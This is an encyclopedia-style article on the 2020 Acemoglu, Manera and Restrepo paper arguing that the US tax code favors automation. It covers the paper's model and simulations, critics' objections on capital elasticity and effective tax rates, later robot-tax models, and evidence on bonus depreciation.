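# Reception and influence of Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's work on taxes and automation

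## What the 2020 paper and its companion brief claimed

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) argues that the US tax system leads firms to automate work that people should still be doing. It claims that the United States taxes labor too heavily and equipment and software too lightly, so firms replace workers even in tasks where a machine has almost no advantage. Economists, journalists and think tanks have since used and disputed the claim, and it came up again in the 2026 debate over how to tax AI.

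When the paper appeared, Daron Acemoglu was an Institute Professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Andrea Manera was a graduate student there, and Pascual Restrepo was an assistant professor at Boston University. Manera finished a doctorate at MIT in May 2022, with Acemoglu as one of three advisors, and joined the International Monetary Fund that September. Restrepo is now at Yale, according to his profile at the Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work.

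Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo first presented the work in March 2020 at the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, a conference and journal run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated a working paper in April, and the journal version appeared in the Spring 2020 issue. That autumn they wrote a short version for policymakers, "Taxes, Automation, and the Future of Labor", as part of MIT's Task Force on the Work of the Future.

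### The argument

In the paper's model, production consists of many tasks, and a firm can assign each one to a worker or a machine. Firms first automate the tasks where machines have the greatest advantage, and they stop at the point where a worker and a machine cost the same. The last task automated therefore saves the firm almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo had earlier used the term "so-so automation" for automation that displaces workers but reduces costs only slightly.

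In a labor market without taxes or frictions this would be harmless, because the wage of the last worker hired would just make up for the time and effort the job takes. Taxes upset that balance, and so does what economists call a labor wedge, a gap between the market wage and the lowest wage a worker would accept. The wedge can arise from bargaining or from firms paying extra to get more effort, and it keeps employment too low even before any tax. Acemoglu and colleagues set it at 15 percent, the midpoint of most estimates of the permanent drop in earnings after losing a job.

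Suppose a task costs a firm $100 when a worker does it. With a labor tax of 25.5 percent and a wedge of 15 percent, the worker's own cost of doing it is about $63. The other $37 is a gain, split between tax revenue and the worker. If a machine can do the task for $95, the firm saves $5 by switching, but society loses the $37 if the worker finds no other work. The true loss is smaller because some displaced workers find other jobs and the machine brings in a little tax. It is still large compared with the firm's saving, which shrinks to zero at the cutoff, where the machine and the worker cost the firm the same.

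One remedy is an automation tax, which in the paper means an extra tax on using capital in tasks where labor still has a comparative advantage. If no other tax changes, the authors prefer a rate of 10.15 percent. A firm then automates a task only if doing so cuts the cost by more than 10.15 percent, so it keeps the worker rather than adopt the $95 machine but still adopts one that does the work for $85. The tax would thus leave the most productive robots alone, which is why the authors distinguish it from a general robot tax.

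They do not regard it as the best policy, though. If a government can set the taxes on labor and capital freely, it should correct those and leave automation to firms. The best rates follow from two formulas:

τₖ / (1 − τₖ) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × (1 / εₖ)

τₗ / (1 − τₗ) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × (1 / εₗ) − ϱ / (1 + μ)

Here τₖ and τₗ are the tax rates on capital and labor, ϱ is the labor wedge, and μ measures the social value of public revenue. The capital supply elasticity, εₖ, is the percentage change in capital supplied when the share of its return kept after tax rises by one percent, and εₗ is the equivalent for labor. The more a tax reduces the supply of capital or labor, the lower that tax should be.

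Acemoglu and colleagues put the labor elasticity at 0.7 and the capital elasticity at 0.65, a figure other economists immediately contested. The results imply a value of about 0.236 for μ / (1 + μ). Dividing this by 0.65 gives 0.363, which corresponds to a capital tax of 26.65 percent. For labor, dividing by 0.7 gives 0.337, and subtracting 0.115 for the wedge leaves a value that corresponds to a labor tax of 18.22 percent. Because the elasticities are so close, the wedge accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two rates. But under Acemoglu and colleagues' test, the finding that labor bears too much tax holds even with the wedge set to zero.

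### The measured tax rates

The tax code sets no single rate for labor or capital, so Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated effective tax rates to compare with the optimal ones. An effective rate is the share of a wage or a return on capital that goes to tax, after counting deductions, allowances and all layers of tax.

To estimate the tax rate on labor, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo combined the 15.3 percent payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10 percent for people below the 95th percentile of earnings. They also adjusted for benefits such as health insurance, which are untaxed but which workers value at only about 65 cents on the dollar, and arrived at a rate of 25.5 percent. People who take a job can also lose welfare or disability payments, which acts like a further tax of roughly 8 percent and brings the upper estimate to 33.5 percent.

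Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo measured the tax on capital as the gap between what a firm earns on an investment and what its investors keep, averaged across types of business and across debt and equity. The effective rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform, though other researchers dispute the last figure. Buildings faced a higher rate than machines by the end of the period, but the authors set buildings aside because automation uses equipment and software.

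About half of the fall came from more generous depreciation rules. Firms ordinarily deduct the cost of a machine from taxable income over several years. Bonus depreciation lets them deduct much or all of it in the first year, and at 100 percent it is called expensing. Congress introduced a 30 percent bonus in 2002 and later raised it to 50 percent, then to 100 percent in the 2017 law. Expensing cancels the corporate tax on a marginal investment funded with equity, leaving only the shareholders' own tax. A company that borrows can also deduct its interest, so its effective rate can fall below zero.

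### What the simulations found

Acemoglu and colleagues took the system of the 2010s, before the 2017 reform, as their starting point and changed it in four ways.

| Policy | Labor tax | Capital tax | Automation tax | Employment | Labor share | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010s system | 25.50% | 10.00% | none | – | 56.00% | – |
| Optimal taxes | 18.22% | 26.65% | none | +4.02% | 56.78% | +0.38% |
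| Automation tax alone | 25.50% | 10.00% | 10.15% | +1.14% | 57.93% | +0.09% |
| Automation tax, new capital tax | 25.50% | 8.39% | 12.90% | +1.59% | 58.44% | +0.14% |
| Automation tax, new labor tax | 24.89% | 10.00% | 13.07% | +1.96% | 58.54% | +0.18% |

Under optimal taxes, the labor share (the part of national income paid to workers) rises by 0.78 percentage points, and the range of automated tasks shrinks by 4.1 percent. Welfare rises much less than employment, by the equivalent of 0.38 percent more consumption, because people who take the new jobs give up time they valued. An automation tax alone raises the labor share more than twice as much as optimal taxes do but yields about a quarter of the welfare gain, so in this model a higher labor share is a poor sign of better policy.

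The fourth row includes a cut in capital taxes even though they are already low. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that using more capital in tasks machines already do raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks. In their account, the spread of machines into new tasks hurts workers, and the automation tax limits that spread. So when a government cannot lower the tax on labor, they find that cutting capital taxes while limiting marginal automation is better than either the current system or an automation tax alone.

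Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also used their model to compare the capital tax cuts made between 2000 and the mid-2010s with alternative policies. In the model, the cuts raised employment by 1.01 percent, at a cost to the government of $162,851 per job. Spending the same revenue on lower labor taxes would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at $45,954 per job. Pairing a capital tax cut with an automation tax would have raised it by 2.43 percent, at $67,316 per job.

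These results all come from a calibrated model with inputs taken from other studies, not from observing how tax changes affected automation and jobs. The strength of the automation response, for instance, is based on an estimate by the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that a 10 percent fall in the cost of using capital lowers the labor share by 0.83 to 1.67 points in the long run. Changing the inputs changes the results considerably. With the 33.5 percent labor tax, switching to optimal taxes raises employment by 6.07 percent and welfare by 0.81 percent. Letting workers' investment in skills respond to taxes lowers the optimal labor tax to 16.90 percent and raises the optimal capital tax to 29.21 percent.

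### The numbers changed between versions

In the March 2020 conference draft, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) gave different figures. They estimated that optimal policy would raise employment by 5.85 percent, the labor share by 0.53 points and welfare by 0.61 percent. Brookings' summary for the same conference, *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), has a third set of figures.

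| Version | Optimal labor tax | Optimal capital tax | Employment | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings summary | 9% | 22% | +6.5% | +1.1 points |
| Conference draft | 15.66% | 24.65% | +5.85% | +0.53 points |
| Journal version | 18.22% | 26.65% | +4.02% | +0.78 points |

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo did not explain the revision in the journal version. The draft's model used a single period with no depreciation and matched a labor share of 60 percent, while the published model has two periods, subtracts depreciation from the return on capital and matches a labor share of 56 percent. Any of these changes could have shifted the results, but how much each one did is unknown. The direction of the conclusion stayed the same, but the employment gain shrank by almost a third between the draft and the journal version.

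### The MIT brief

The brief came out months after the conference and still used the draft's numbers. Brown, in *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'*, an article for MIT's business school, reported its central estimate as a 5.85 percent rise in employment and a 0.53 percentage point rise in the labor share from "more balanced" taxes on capital and labor. That phrase understates the change simulated in the conference draft, where the employment gain requires a capital tax of 24.65 percent, well above the labor tax of 15.66 percent. The estimate therefore does not apply to equal rates, which would be a smaller reform.

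The brief replaced the formulas with a distinction between kinds of technology. Some machines help workers produce more, some improve tasks that are already automated, and some take over work that people were doing. In an example relayed by Brown, self-checkout kiosks displace cashiers without adding much to productivity. The brief also reduced the theory of optimal taxes to a rule of thumb that capital and labor should face similar rates, since neither responds very strongly to taxation. It defended a neutral system as "at least agnostic in its treatment of these factors", even if some excessive automation remained.

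Brown reported the brief's figure for the capital tax rate as an average that had fallen to 5 percent "in the 2000s and 2010s", and counted buildings as part of capital. In the paper, the 5 percent rate applies only to equipment and software after the 2017 reform; the rate was 10 percent for most of the 2010s. Acemoglu was more exact about the assets in an October 2020 interview about the brief for MIT News' *3 Questions*, saying that the tax on equipment and software had averaged around 15 percent in the 1980s and 1990s and was now about 5 percent.

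He was less precise about the labor tax. He explained that a 25 percent tax means an employer spends $125 for a worker to receive $100. The paper defines the rate as a share of what the employer pays, so by that definition the employer spends about $134 for the worker to receive $100.

In the same interview, Acemoglu described a job that ten workers could do for $950,000 a year and a software package could do as well for $1 million. Without taxes, no firm would buy the software. A 25 percent tax on wages and a 5 percent tax on software would make the software cheaper, at $1.05 million against roughly $1.19 million, so a firm would choose the option that uses more resources. This example is starker than the paper's typical marginal task, where the machine costs about the same as the worker.

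Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo raised the idea of taxing automation technologies that bring little productivity gain, but conceded that these would be hard to tell apart from useful ones. Acemoglu gave MIT News a simpler recommendation, to return to the tax structure of the 1990s, which would still favor capital, but by less, and would raise revenue. In the paper's closing remarks, the authors similarly leaned toward higher corporate income taxes and smaller depreciation allowances. Acemoglu also wanted lower payroll taxes, but thought Congress less likely to pass them while deficits were growing. In the paper's simulations, payroll tax cuts created jobs at less than a third of the cost per job of past capital tax cuts.

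## Objections to the model and the authors' replies

Brookings printed the journal article with comments by Lawrence Katz, a labor economist at Harvard, and Eric Zwick, a tax economist at the University of Chicago, and a summary of the conference discussion. They questioned the numbers used in the model and the practicality of an automation tax, but not the model's logic. Zwick (2020) concluded in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"* that other defensible assumptions about capital would change the size of the results, though he thought their direction was better supported.

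### How strongly the supply of capital responds to tax

In the paper's formula, the optimal capital tax falls as the elasticity of capital supply rises, and it also depends on μ, the social value of public revenue. Acemoglu and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor. Zwick was surprised that the two were so close, since most economists think capital is more elastic than labor.

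The 0.65 elasticity comes from studies of wealth taxes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia, which found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.65 over four to eight years. The Danish study, by Katrine Jakobsen and three coauthors, also used a model of lifetime saving to project long-run responses. The projected elasticity was 0.58 for the wealthy and 1.15 for the very wealthy with an after-tax return of 5 percent, and 1 and 1.9 with a return of 7 percent. In his conference slides, Zwick called the estimate very sensitive to the assumed return. He also doubted that the behavior of a small group of taxpayers could show how a whole economy's capital responds.

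As an alternative, he cited Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro, who estimated elasticities of 6 to 14 from the first round of bonus depreciation. In the general discussion, Stanford economist Robert Hall recalled an argument from the 1970s that the elasticity is infinite, and said the optimal capital tax would then be about 10 percent instead of 27 percent. He considered any elasticity below one extremely low. He argued that wealthy people supply most of the capital in a rich country, so the saving of a typical household is irrelevant.

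The formula is very sensitive to this choice. These are the rates it gives if μ stays at the value behind the paper's baseline:

| Capital supply elasticity | Optimal capital tax | Origin of the elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 27% | Baseline of the 2020 paper |
| 1 | 19% | Highest value in the paper's main checks |
| 1.9 | 11% | Very wealthy Danes, 7 percent return |
| 6 | 4% | House and Shapiro, low end |
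| 14 | 2% | House and Shapiro, high end |
| Infinite | 0% | The case Hall raised |

The true rates at high finite elasticities would be somewhat higher, because a government that collects less from capital must collect more from labor, which raises μ. With an infinite elasticity, the formula gives zero for any μ. Hall's 10 percent must therefore come from some other calculation, which the printed discussion omits.

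Acemoglu agreed that the parameter matters a great deal and that the evidence on it is noisy. But he said that one firm can easily attract capital from elsewhere, while the economy as a whole gets more only if people save more or money comes in from abroad. He called an infinite elasticity a natural benchmark for economists but a very special case, and said the best studies found a value of about 0.7. The paper draws the same distinction between one firm and the whole economy. It also notes that House and Shapiro attributed the large response they found to the bonus being temporary, whereas the formula is for permanent taxes. That is a good answer to the estimates of 6 to 14. It answers Hall's point about who owns capital less well, since in the Danish study the very wealthy respond about twice as strongly as the merely wealthy.

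Restrepo added that the gains in employment and welfare persisted at higher elasticities. According to the printed summary, Acemoglu also attributed the large employment effects to the elasticities the authors chose, which is hard to reconcile with Restrepo's claim. In the paper's main text, Acemoglu and colleagues report that the tax system remains biased against labor at an elasticity of 1, and that optimal taxes raise employment by 2 to 10 percent over a wide range of inputs. They leave higher capital elasticities to an online appendix.

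Their test for bias calculates μ, the value public revenue would need to have to justify each existing tax. With the baseline figures, a 25.5 percent labor tax is justified only if μ is about 0.45, and a 10 percent capital tax only if μ is about 0.08, so the government taxes labor too heavily relative to capital. The μ for capital rises with the capital elasticity and matches the μ for labor at an elasticity of about 2.8, or 2.2 without the labor wedge. Above that threshold, capital is overtaxed relative to labor. The finding of a bias against labor therefore holds for every wealth-tax estimate the paper cites, but not for House and Shapiro's values. With the 5 percent capital tax the authors calculate for the years after 2017, the threshold rises to about 5.9.

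Katz raised a more difficult combination for the paper's argument. He thought the capital elasticity might exceed one, because capital moves easily between countries, while the labor elasticity might lie below the range the authors considered. The paper's capital estimates come from small, open economies, so they presumably include money leaving the country, which partly answers his point about capital. But at a labor elasticity of 0.46, the lowest the authors tried, the crossing point falls to about 1.9, and without the labor wedge it falls to 1.4. The Danish estimates could reach those values.

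An older theoretical argument also holds that capital should not be taxed in the long run. It usually assumes that a government can build up assets and use them to fund its spending. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo assume that the government balances its budget in every period. They argue that without the balanced-budget assumption, and with a finite capital elasticity, the best long-run taxes on capital and labor both go to zero, and a labor wedge turns the labor tax into a subsidy. Neither version supports taxing labor heavily and capital lightly.

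### Frictions in the two markets

The baseline model includes a labor wedge, which is a reason to tax labor lightly, but no similar wedge in the capital market. Zwick observed that the entire field of corporate finance studies capital-market wedges. Lenders know less than borrowers, managers pursue their own interests, and contracts cannot cover everything, so firms may invest too little even before any tax. A capital wedge would be a reason to tax capital lightly too, and Zwick suggested restating the results in terms of the difference between the two wedges.

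In a separate section of the journal version, Acemoglu and colleagues defend leaving out a capital wedge. They argue that lost earnings after a layoff give a natural measure of the labor wedge, while nothing comparable exists for capital. They add that large companies with plenty of cash should not face a capital wedge, and that the deduction for interest more than offsets any extra cost of borrowing. To check this, they first treated all investment as funded by equity, which raises the effective capital tax from 10 to 12 percent and barely changes the results. They then added a capital wedge of 15 percent, equal to the one for labor. The gains in employment and welfare fell by about half, which would leave an employment gain of around 2 percent. They concluded that the unequal treatment of the two markets does not drive their results, although it accounts for about half of the size of those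 results.

MIT economist James Poterba mentioned benefits of investment that the model leaves out. Buying equipment may speed the spread of new technology, and low taxes on software may make up for the limits on patenting it. Poterba could not quantify these benefits, and Acemoglu agreed that the subject needed more discussion.

Katz questioned the labor wedge from the other direction. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers had argued in the same Brookings volume that American workers had lost much of their bargaining power. Katz reasoned that, if so, the labor wedge had shrunk, perhaps by enough to offset the fall in capital taxes. The printed discussion includes no reply. The objection doesn't undermine the paper's claim about the level of taxes, since the test for bias gives the same result with no wedge at all. The claim that the problem has worsened since 2000 is more vulnerable, because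 the simulations of past tax cuts hold the wedge fixed.

### Collecting an automation tax

To apply the automation tax as the paper defines it, a tax office would have to know which task a machine performs and how well a person could do it. Katz pointed out that the US tax code sorts assets by type and by how long they last, and that neither is a good guide to the tasks they perform. Even within a narrow class such as software, some purchases make workers more productive and others replace them. He suggested matching types of capital to federal data on what each occupation does, but expected this to be "a daunting task". He thought tying a firm's capital tax to whether it keeps its staff would be no better, because many other things affect hiring. He preferred wage subsidies and training for the workers most at risk.

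Both commenters also expected companies to relabel their machines. Zwick gave the example of bonus depreciation, which covers equipment but not most building costs. A consulting field called cost segregation developed to reclassify items such as the fixed interior features of new buildings as shorter-lived assets that qualify. It now has a professional society and a code of ethics. A tax that depended on tasks would offer much more room for such reclassification, and Zwick predicted that it would increase employment most among accountants.

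Acemoglu conceded that the practicality of the tax needed rethinking. He replied that the government would not need one if it set the taxes on labor and capital correctly, and that if an automation tax proved unworkable, cutting payroll taxes and reducing the subsidy to capital would still help. On the paper's own figures, dropping the automation tax weakens the argument little, because optimal taxes raise welfare much more than an automation tax alone. But the authors had proposed the automation tax for cases where politics or the fear of capital leaving the country rules out the better reform, so his fallback assumes that those obstacles are gone. The paper offers another way to get the same result, a labor subsidy combined with a tax on the output of the tasks that the automation tax would target, but a tax office would still have to identify those tasks.

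### Trade and spillovers

The model describes a single economy with no foreign competitors. There, a machine that saves a firm very little can still displace many workers. But a firm that competes with imports may need even small savings to stay in business. As evidence that this matters, Katz cited a study by Philippe Aghion and three coauthors, which found that automation in France significantly raised employment in industries facing international competition, including among less-skilled workers, but not in other industries. If so, a tax on marginal automation could destroy some of the jobs it was meant to protect.

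Katz also doubted that anyone could tell so-so automation from the early stage of something larger. His example was the self-driving long-haul truck, which might at first displace many drivers for a small gain, making it an obvious target for an automation tax. But it might also prompt new investment in highways and logistics and make long-distance transport much cheaper. Perishable or handmade goods that now sell only locally could then reach distant markets, and short-haul trucking and logistics would need more workers.

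The printed replies do not address either point. In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge a related exception. If firms have already automated everything that technology allows, automating the next task may bring a large saving, and the case for holding automation back can fail. Their extension on innovation, by contrast, goes against Katz. They argue in it that past tax policy has probably steered inventors too far toward automation, so the government may need to redirect research even after fixing its taxes. They do not quantify this.

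Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, was disappointed that the authors had not used differences in relative tax rates across countries, industries and kinds of investment to show directly that taxes affect automation. He also asked whether the model allowed for low-skilled workers whom no employer would hire at the minimum wage, or for skilled workers who lose much of their income because their skills do not transfer.

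### Robot taxes in other models

In September 2026, Henrik Kleven and Owen Zidar returned to the question in *Automation and Optimal Taxation* with another task-based theory. Kleven had coauthored the Danish study behind the 0.65 figure, and Acemoglu and colleagues had thanked Zidar for comments on their paper.

Most other models of robot taxes are primarily concerned with inequality. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2019), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that taxing robots under the existing US income tax would reduce inequality, but with a substantial loss of efficiency. If the government also paid everyone a lump sum, a robot tax was optimal as long as automation was partial. Acemoglu and colleagues cited an earlier version of the paper and described their work as complementary, because they aimed to raise employment rather than redistribute income.

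Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, found that the best robot tax is zero, which appears to directly contradict Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo. Their model has skilled workers, unskilled workers and a small class of capitalists. Robots and AI compete with the unskilled workers. Nakatani and Miyamoto made robots and AI 50 percent more productive, then varied one tax at a time, with any extra revenue going to unskilled workers. The best tax on capital income was 3.6 percent, and moving to it raised welfare by only 0.01 percent.

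The robot tax stays low unless machines can replace people very easily. The elasticity of substitution measures this ease, and Nakatani and Miyamoto set it at 1.9.

| Elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled workers | Optimal robot tax | Optimal capital income tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (baseline) | 0% | 3.6% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 22.7% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 30.2% |

Nakatani and Miyamoto do not cite the 2020 paper, and their finding of a zero robot tax does not test its automation tax. Their robot tax falls on all automation capital, including the highly productive machines that Acemoglu and colleagues wanted to spare. The labor market in their model also has no frictions, so an extra job brings none of the gain that the labor wedge creates.

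The two papers disagree about the ordinary capital tax, and much of the disagreement goes back to Hall's objection. Capitalists in Nakatani and Miyamoto's model save until their after-tax return falls to a fixed rate of about 6 percent, which makes the long-run supply of capital infinitely elastic. Acemoglu had rejected that assumption. Both papers favor lower taxes on labor, and Nakatani and Miyamoto would cut the tax on unskilled wages from 18.4 to 14.3 percent. However, unskilled workers end up slightly worse off in their model, because they work more and the gains go to everyone else.

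The results of *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* also changed substantially between versions. In an earlier version, the best robot and capital income taxes were zero throughout, even when machines replaced workers very easily, and the best consumption tax was 3.8 percent. In the July 2026 revision, the best consumption tax is 66.8 percent, which the authors warn against reading as a policy proposal.

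## Disputes over the tax rates, and studies of what firms did

The claim that the tax code favors machines depends on estimates that labor is taxed at about 25 percent and equipment and software at 5 to 10 percent. Some critics think Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo measured the capital rate badly, and others think they compared the wrong rates. Even if the rates are right, they might not change how much firms automate. Studies of bonus depreciation provide some evidence on this.

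### How the paper built its rates

For a machine that a corporation buys with shareholders' money, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the effective tax rate in two steps:

firm's return = [(1 − ατ) / (1 − τ)] × (r + δ) − δ

effective tax rate = 1 − (investors' return after their own tax / firm's return)

Here τ is the corporate tax rate, r is the return shareholders require before their own tax, and δ is the rate at which the machine loses value. The term α is the present value of the deductions on each dollar spent, so later deductions count for less. Under expensing, α equals 1 and the corporate tax rate cancels out of the formula.

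Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated the corporate tax rate, τ, from tax receipts because many companies pay less than the statutory rate. They divided the corporate tax paid each year by corporations' operating surplus after depreciation deductions. This rate rose from 25 percent in 1981 to 35 percent in 2000, then fell to 17.5 percent in 2018. Shareholders' own tax was usually about 15 percent. For depreciation allowances, α, they applied the official schedules to each type of asset and assumed that firms expect current rules to last. They made similar calculations for borrowed money and for businesses that pay no corporate tax.

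The corporate rate was unusually high in 2000, so measuring from that year makes the later fall look steeper. In the early 1980s, firms could claim an investment tax credit on top of fast depreciation. Zwick thought those rules were more generous to capital than the recent depreciation bonuses, so he was unsure that capital taxes had become much more favorable since.

Acemoglu and colleagues used the full payroll tax in their labor rate because most jobs at risk of automation pay middling wages, well below the level where part of that tax stops. Average payroll and income tax rates for all workers would have given nearly the same total. To check their labor and capital rates, they applied them to the country's income and got revenue of 18.6 percent of GDP, against an actual 18.7 percent. This is a weaker check on the capital rate, since capital contributes little of the revenue.

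### Delayed tax and lower tax

Zwick's main doubt about the 10 percent capital rate was that a rate based on tax receipts and operating surplus would make delayed taxes look like lower taxes. Bonus depreciation lets firms take the same deductions sooner, so receipts fall at first and rise later.

Without expensing, a firm that buys a $100 machine and faces a 21 percent tax rate might deduct $20 a year for five years, starting in the year of purchase. With expensing, it deducts the whole $100 at once, which cuts its first-year tax by $16.80 and raises its tax over the next four years by the same total. The firm gains only the interest on the delayed tax, worth about $1.19 at 3 percent interest or $2.57 at 7 percent.

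If the firm earns $200 before depreciation, expensing cuts its first-year tax from $37.80 to $21. As a share of the $200, the tax falls from 18.9 to 10.5 percent, which is the error Zwick feared. But Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo explain in the appendix to their conference draft that they subtract the depreciation firms claim for tax, not the national accounts' estimate of wear and tear. On that basis the firm's profit falls from $180 to $100 along with its tax, and the rate stays at 21 percent. The gain from timing enters only through α, at its present value, so the paper's method largely avoids the problem.

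Dividing by the operating surplus also understates the corporate tax rate, because the surplus includes interest that companies pay and can deduct. Under expensing, this hardly matters for equity-financed investment, where the corporate tax drops out, but it makes the tax on debt-financed investment look too high, because the understated rate makes the interest deduction look less valuable.

Zwick also argued that bonus depreciation should barely move the effective rate when interest rates are low. But the effect is larger than one would expect from the $1.19, because the effective rate is a share of the machine's net return. With the paper's averages for equipment, that return is worth only about $23 over the life of a $100 machine, so losing the $1.19 would add about 6 percentage points to the effective rate at the company level. It is therefore plausible that depreciation rules explain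 about half of the fall since 2000, as the paper found.

### Official rates after the 2025 tax law

Adam Michel, a tax analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, revived the timing objection during the 2026 debate over AI taxes. His *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026) blamed the low capital rate largely on a failure to account for delayed tax. Official estimates that do account for it show otherwise.

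When the 2020 paper appeared, 100 percent bonus depreciation was temporary. The rate fell to 80 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in 2025, and the bonus would have ended in 2027. The 2025 tax law restored the full bonus and made it permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) compares tax rates before and after the change. It uses statutory tax rates and counts each deduction at its present value.

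| Investment | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate equipment, average financing | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Corporate equipment, equity | 16.1% | 9.3% |
| Corporate equipment, debt | −10.7% | −21.2% |
| Ready-made software, corporate | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Equipment in other businesses | 8.2% | −2.9% |
| Factory buildings, corporate | 23.5% | 1.8% |
| Commercial and health-care buildings, corporate | 22.2% | 22.1% |

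The new rates on corporate equipment and software are slightly below the 5 percent that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated for the years after 2017, so their figure doesn't depend on an error about timing. The Congressional Budget Office published higher rates in 2014, mostly because it left out bonus depreciation on the grounds that Congress might not extend it, a reason that no longer applies.

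The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* also estimates a large cut in the 2025 tax rate on new investment, averaging 6 percentage points for corporations and 8 for businesses whose owners pay the tax.

A large change in the effective tax rate can change the cost of using a machine only slightly, because most of that cost is depreciation. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the expensing changes lowered the cost of using business assets by 2.3 percent and would raise investment by about 1.4 percent. If the labor share responds as strongly as Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated, a 2.3 percent fall in cost would lower it by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points in the long run, compared with an actual fall of about 7 points in private business outside farming between 1980 and 2017. Bonus depreciation can therefore explain much of the fall in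 the tax rate without explaining much of the rise in automation, so Zwick's broader point holds up better than his criticism of the measurement.

### Which rates to compare

Michel's other objections concern the comparison between labor and capital, as do most of those from Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors lower taxes on investment. Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* responds to Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's 2020 brief. Both men defend expensing as equal treatment. A firm deducts wages in the year it pays them, so they argue it should be able to deduct a machine just as quickly.

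They have a point about the corporate tax. With expensing and no borrowing, it discourages neither the last worker hired nor the last machine bought. But the worker then pays income and payroll tax on the wage, and the paper's rates include those taxes along with the ones investors pay. If the firm borrows, the corporate tax favors the machine, because the firm deducts its interest too. Equipment bought with debt therefore has a rate of −21.2 percent, a net subsidy.

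Michel regards the employer's share of the payroll tax as the only significant difference left in the firm's own choice between workers and machines. He notes that economists generally think employers pass this tax on to workers through lower pay. If so, the tax doesn't make workers more expensive to hire and gives the firm no reason to replace them. However, the loss in the paper's model comes from the gap between what a firm pays for a worker and what the worker gives up to do the job, which exists whoever bears the tax. Michel accepts that the payroll tax changes workers' behavior, which is the effect the paper's labor supply elasticity measures.

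Michel and Watson also cite other estimates of the tax rates. The Treasury puts the average federal tax on labor at 17 percent, according to Michel, and the economist Kyle Pomerleau puts average effective rates on investment mostly between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. Watson cites Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that capital bore higher taxes than labor over the 20th century and only slightly lower ones by 2018.

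The choice of capital rate could reverse the paper's conclusion. Under its own test, with the baseline elasticities and labor wedge, a labor tax of 25.5 percent is in balance with a capital tax of about 32 percent, and a labor tax of 17 percent with one of about 26 percent. With Pomerleau's rates, the bias against labor would mostly disappear or turn into a bias against capital. With the Congressional Research Service's rates, the bias against labor remains, even with the Treasury's lower figure for labor.

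Average rates include tax on profits well above the minimum investors require, while a marginal rate applies to an investment that only just pays for itself. The marginal rate suits the paper's question better because the last task a firm automates is one where the machine barely pays for itself. An average rate is more useful for predicting whether a company will take on a very profitable project, or in which country. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) also warns that average rates based on a single year's taxes can be a misleading guide to new investment.

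The paper compares a marginal tax rate on capital with a largely average rate on labor, which is not fully consistent. Using a marginal rate for labor as well would probably strengthen its case, because the marginal rate of a progressive income tax is higher than the average rate.

Michel and Watson disagree more fundamentally with Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo about how capital should be taxed. They would exempt the minimum return investors require and tax only profits above it. Michel argues that taxing the minimum return taxes saved wages a second time. On this view, a machine that earns only that return should face a tax rate near zero. Better measurement of tax rates can't settle this dispute, which depends on the theory of capital taxation and on how strongly saving responds to tax.

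Michel also points out that most buildings are still deducted slowly, so the tax code doesn't favor all capital. The official rates support this for commercial buildings. Yet even across all corporate assets except land and inventories, the average marginal rate is only about 7 percent.

### What happened to jobs

In *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (2020), Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared US counties whose industries made them more or less exposed to bonus depreciation. Acemoglu and colleagues report that employment rose by 2 percent and investment by 3.3 percent in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure, relative to one at the 25th. Wages did not change.

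Garrett and colleagues also inferred an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor that grows over time and can exceed one. When the elasticity is above one, cheaper capital lowers the labor share, even if it creates jobs. The 2020 paper has a similar pattern, with an elasticity of 0.5 while the division of tasks is fixed and a long-run calibration based on estimates of 1.2 to 1.5.

In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) used confidential Census data to compare changes in investment and employment at manufacturing plants that benefited more from the policy with changes at plants that benefited less. Investment and employment rose, but wages and productivity did not. In the February 2022 version, Curtis and colleagues reported that demand rose most for production workers, who work directly with machinery.

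Curtis and colleagues then used a model to explain this result. The main reason was that lower costs led plants to produce more and use more of every input. They also found that machines and production workers complement each other in modern manufacturing, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that mostly replaces people.

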